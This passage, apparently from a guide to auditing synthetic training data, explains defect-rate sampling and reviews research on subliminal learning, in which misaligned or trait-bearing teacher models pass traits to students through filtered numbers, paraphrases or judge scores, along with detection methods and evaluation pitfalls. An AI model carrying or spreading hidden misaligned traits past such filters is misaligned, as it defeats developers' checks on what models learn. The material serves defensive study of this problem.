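So a clean sample of 300 would be unlikely if 1% or more of the texts were defective, and the firm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For a clean sample of *n* texts, the limit is about 3/*n*. If the technicians find one defect in 300, the limit rises to 1.6%, and if they find two, it rises to 2.1%.

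A 1% limit could still leave 69 bad pairs among the 6,900. That may be acceptable if the answers are vague, but not if they give wrong temperatures. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take a sample of 3,000 texts with no faults, so the firm would do better to draw a separate sample of 300 from the answers that give temperatures or pressures.

The sample must come from the finished dataset, and the firm can't keep drawing new samples until one is clean. With a defect rate of 1%, ten attempts would produce at least one clean sample about 40% of the time. If the firm repairs the dataset after a failed audit, it should report the failed audit along with the new one.

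The limit also covers only defects that the technicians recognise. If they notice half of the wrong steps, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of about 2% for wrong steps. The sample supports no limit for a defect that no reader can recognise.

### Traits that pass through clean text

In 2025, Cloud and others described a defect of this kind, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher language model to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on the filtered sequences. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, report that the student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to be broadly misaligned, or to act against their developers' intentions, also passed this on through numbers, even after a filter had removed numbers with negative associations.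 In the number experiments, the transfer survived a format filter that discarded 23% to 38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

The effect depends on teacher and student starting from the same base model. Cloud and others proved a theorem about this, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*: one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. A simplified version shows why the subject of the text doesn't matter. Let the student have parameters θ and the teacher θ + Δ. For a given prompt, their outputs differ by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The product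 of this change with Δ is

$$\Delta^{\top} \left( \eta J^{\top} J \Delta \right) = \eta \, \| J \Delta \|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whether the prompt is about owls or numbers. The argument fails if the two have different base models, because their outputs then also differ for other reasons. The argument doesn't show that the student moves far enough for the change to be noticeable. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt, because such a teacher has the same parameters as the base model.

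Number sequences are an odd kind of training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects. A judge scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the filter discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower or contained words associated with the animal. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that had passed. Gisler and colleagues then trained a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. In a further test, the prompted model paraphrased sentences that insulted the animal.

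| Teacher's favourite animal | Increase after unrelated sentences | Increase after insulting sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | – |

The baseline is students trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction. Frequent mentions of dolphins can't explain the result, because neutral paraphrases of the insults didn't significantly raise the preference. There may still be subtle differences in meaning, since no person checked the paraphrases systematically. Even so, a filter this strict would satisfy most developers who rewrite web pages.

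Later experiments confirm the effect but show that it is fragile. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, had each teacher write 30,000 completions and trained students on 10,000 that passed the filter. The transfer was clear in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. With Qwen, three of the ten animals became less popular with students trained on numbers from a teacher that loved them. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the numbers of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones, with an AUC of 0.53. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is pure guessing.)

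Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from training with LoRA, which leaves the model's own parameters fixed and trains small added matrices whose size depends on a number called the rank. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, a Qwen student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, and in 12.9% when tested with no system prompt.

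This makes subliminal learning less of a threat to developers who train all parameters, but the evidence comes from a few small models. The original GPT experiments can't show whether LoRA is necessary because they used OpenAI's training service, whose methods aren't public. The effect also depends on the prompt, so an acceptance test with a different system prompt could miss a trait that later appears when someone uses the training prompt.

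A judge can also transmit a hidden trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students by reinforcement learning on scores from a judge with a hidden preference. The trait passed to the student in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, data and trait. They detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student. Selecting which texts to keep can also transmit a trait, according to work cited in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so a filter may introduce the kind of trait it is meant to remove.

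The simplest precaution is to choose a generator and a judge that don't share the student's base model. This isn't complete protection, because Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence on transfer between different models as mixed. A firm that retrains its generator on the generator's own answers can't take this precaution at all. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that estimating each text's influence and removing the worst texts isn't a reliable alternative.

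Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the student's parameters. Their method, STIFLE, has one teacher write datasets for several different tasks, trains a separate copy of the base model on each, and records how the parameters change. A trait that the teacher passes on through everything should change them by a similar amount every time, while skills vary with the task. The method therefore compares the average change in each direction with its variance:

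$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1} \bar{\Delta}$$

Here Δ̄ is the average change and *S* the matrix of variances and covariances across the tasks. A skill with an average change of 10 and a variance of 25 gets a weight of 0.4, while a trait with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01 gets a weight of 100. The developer then amplifies the resulting direction in a model and reads the model's answers to see what the direction does.

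Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way from seven tasks, without specifying in advance what to look for, and could suppress them with almost no effect on task performance. The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also requires a training run for each task. Testing the finished student directly makes more sense for a firm with one dataset.

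### Counting a trained model's answers

To test a student model for unwanted behaviour, evaluators ask it many questions and count the answers that show the behaviour. They often drop incoherent or off-topic answers before counting, because a bad phrase in the middle of gibberish is weak evidence of how the model behaves. Betley and others did this in their 2025 experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task made models misbehave in unrelated situations.

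Suppose the firm asks student A 1,000 questions. A judge finds 400 of the answers coherent and on topic, and 80 of those recommend an unsafe shortcut. Those 80 are 20% of the answers that passed and 8% of all answers. Student B's answers are more coherent.

| | Student A | Student B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers that pass the filter | 400 | 900 |
| Passing answers with unsafe advice | 80 | 90 |
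| Share of passing answers | 20% | 10% |
| Share of all answers | 8% | 9% |

Student A is twice as bad by one rate and slightly better by the other. The first rate estimates how often a coherent answer is unsafe, and the second estimates how often a user will receive an answer that is both coherent and unsafe. The firm has to report the pass rate and the rate among passing answers, which a reader can multiply to get the second rate. Without the pass rate, training that only makes a model less coherent could appear to have made it more dangerous. For example, if 800 of student A's answers had passed before training and 80 of those had been unsafe, the rate among passing answers would have doubled from 10% to 20% with no increase in the number of unsafe answers.

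The discarded answers may show the behaviour too. If nobody reads the 600 that student A's filter removed, the true share of unsafe answers could be anywhere from 8% to 68%.

Van der Weijden and colleagues found a large change of this kind. They used a judge to sort the students' answers about favourite animals into valid answers, refusals and others. About 99% of Qwen's answers were valid both before training and after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher, but only about half were valid after training on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal. The rest fell into a category that includes answers that reveal the trait but don't follow the requested format. A filter that dropped them as invalid would have removed some of the evidence that the students had picked up the trait.

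With politicians, the pass rate rose instead. Before training, Qwen refused to name a favourite in 20% to 25% of cases. After training on numbers from teachers with a favourite politician, it refused less often and gave more valid answers. An evaluator who looked only at which politician the model named would have missed this change.
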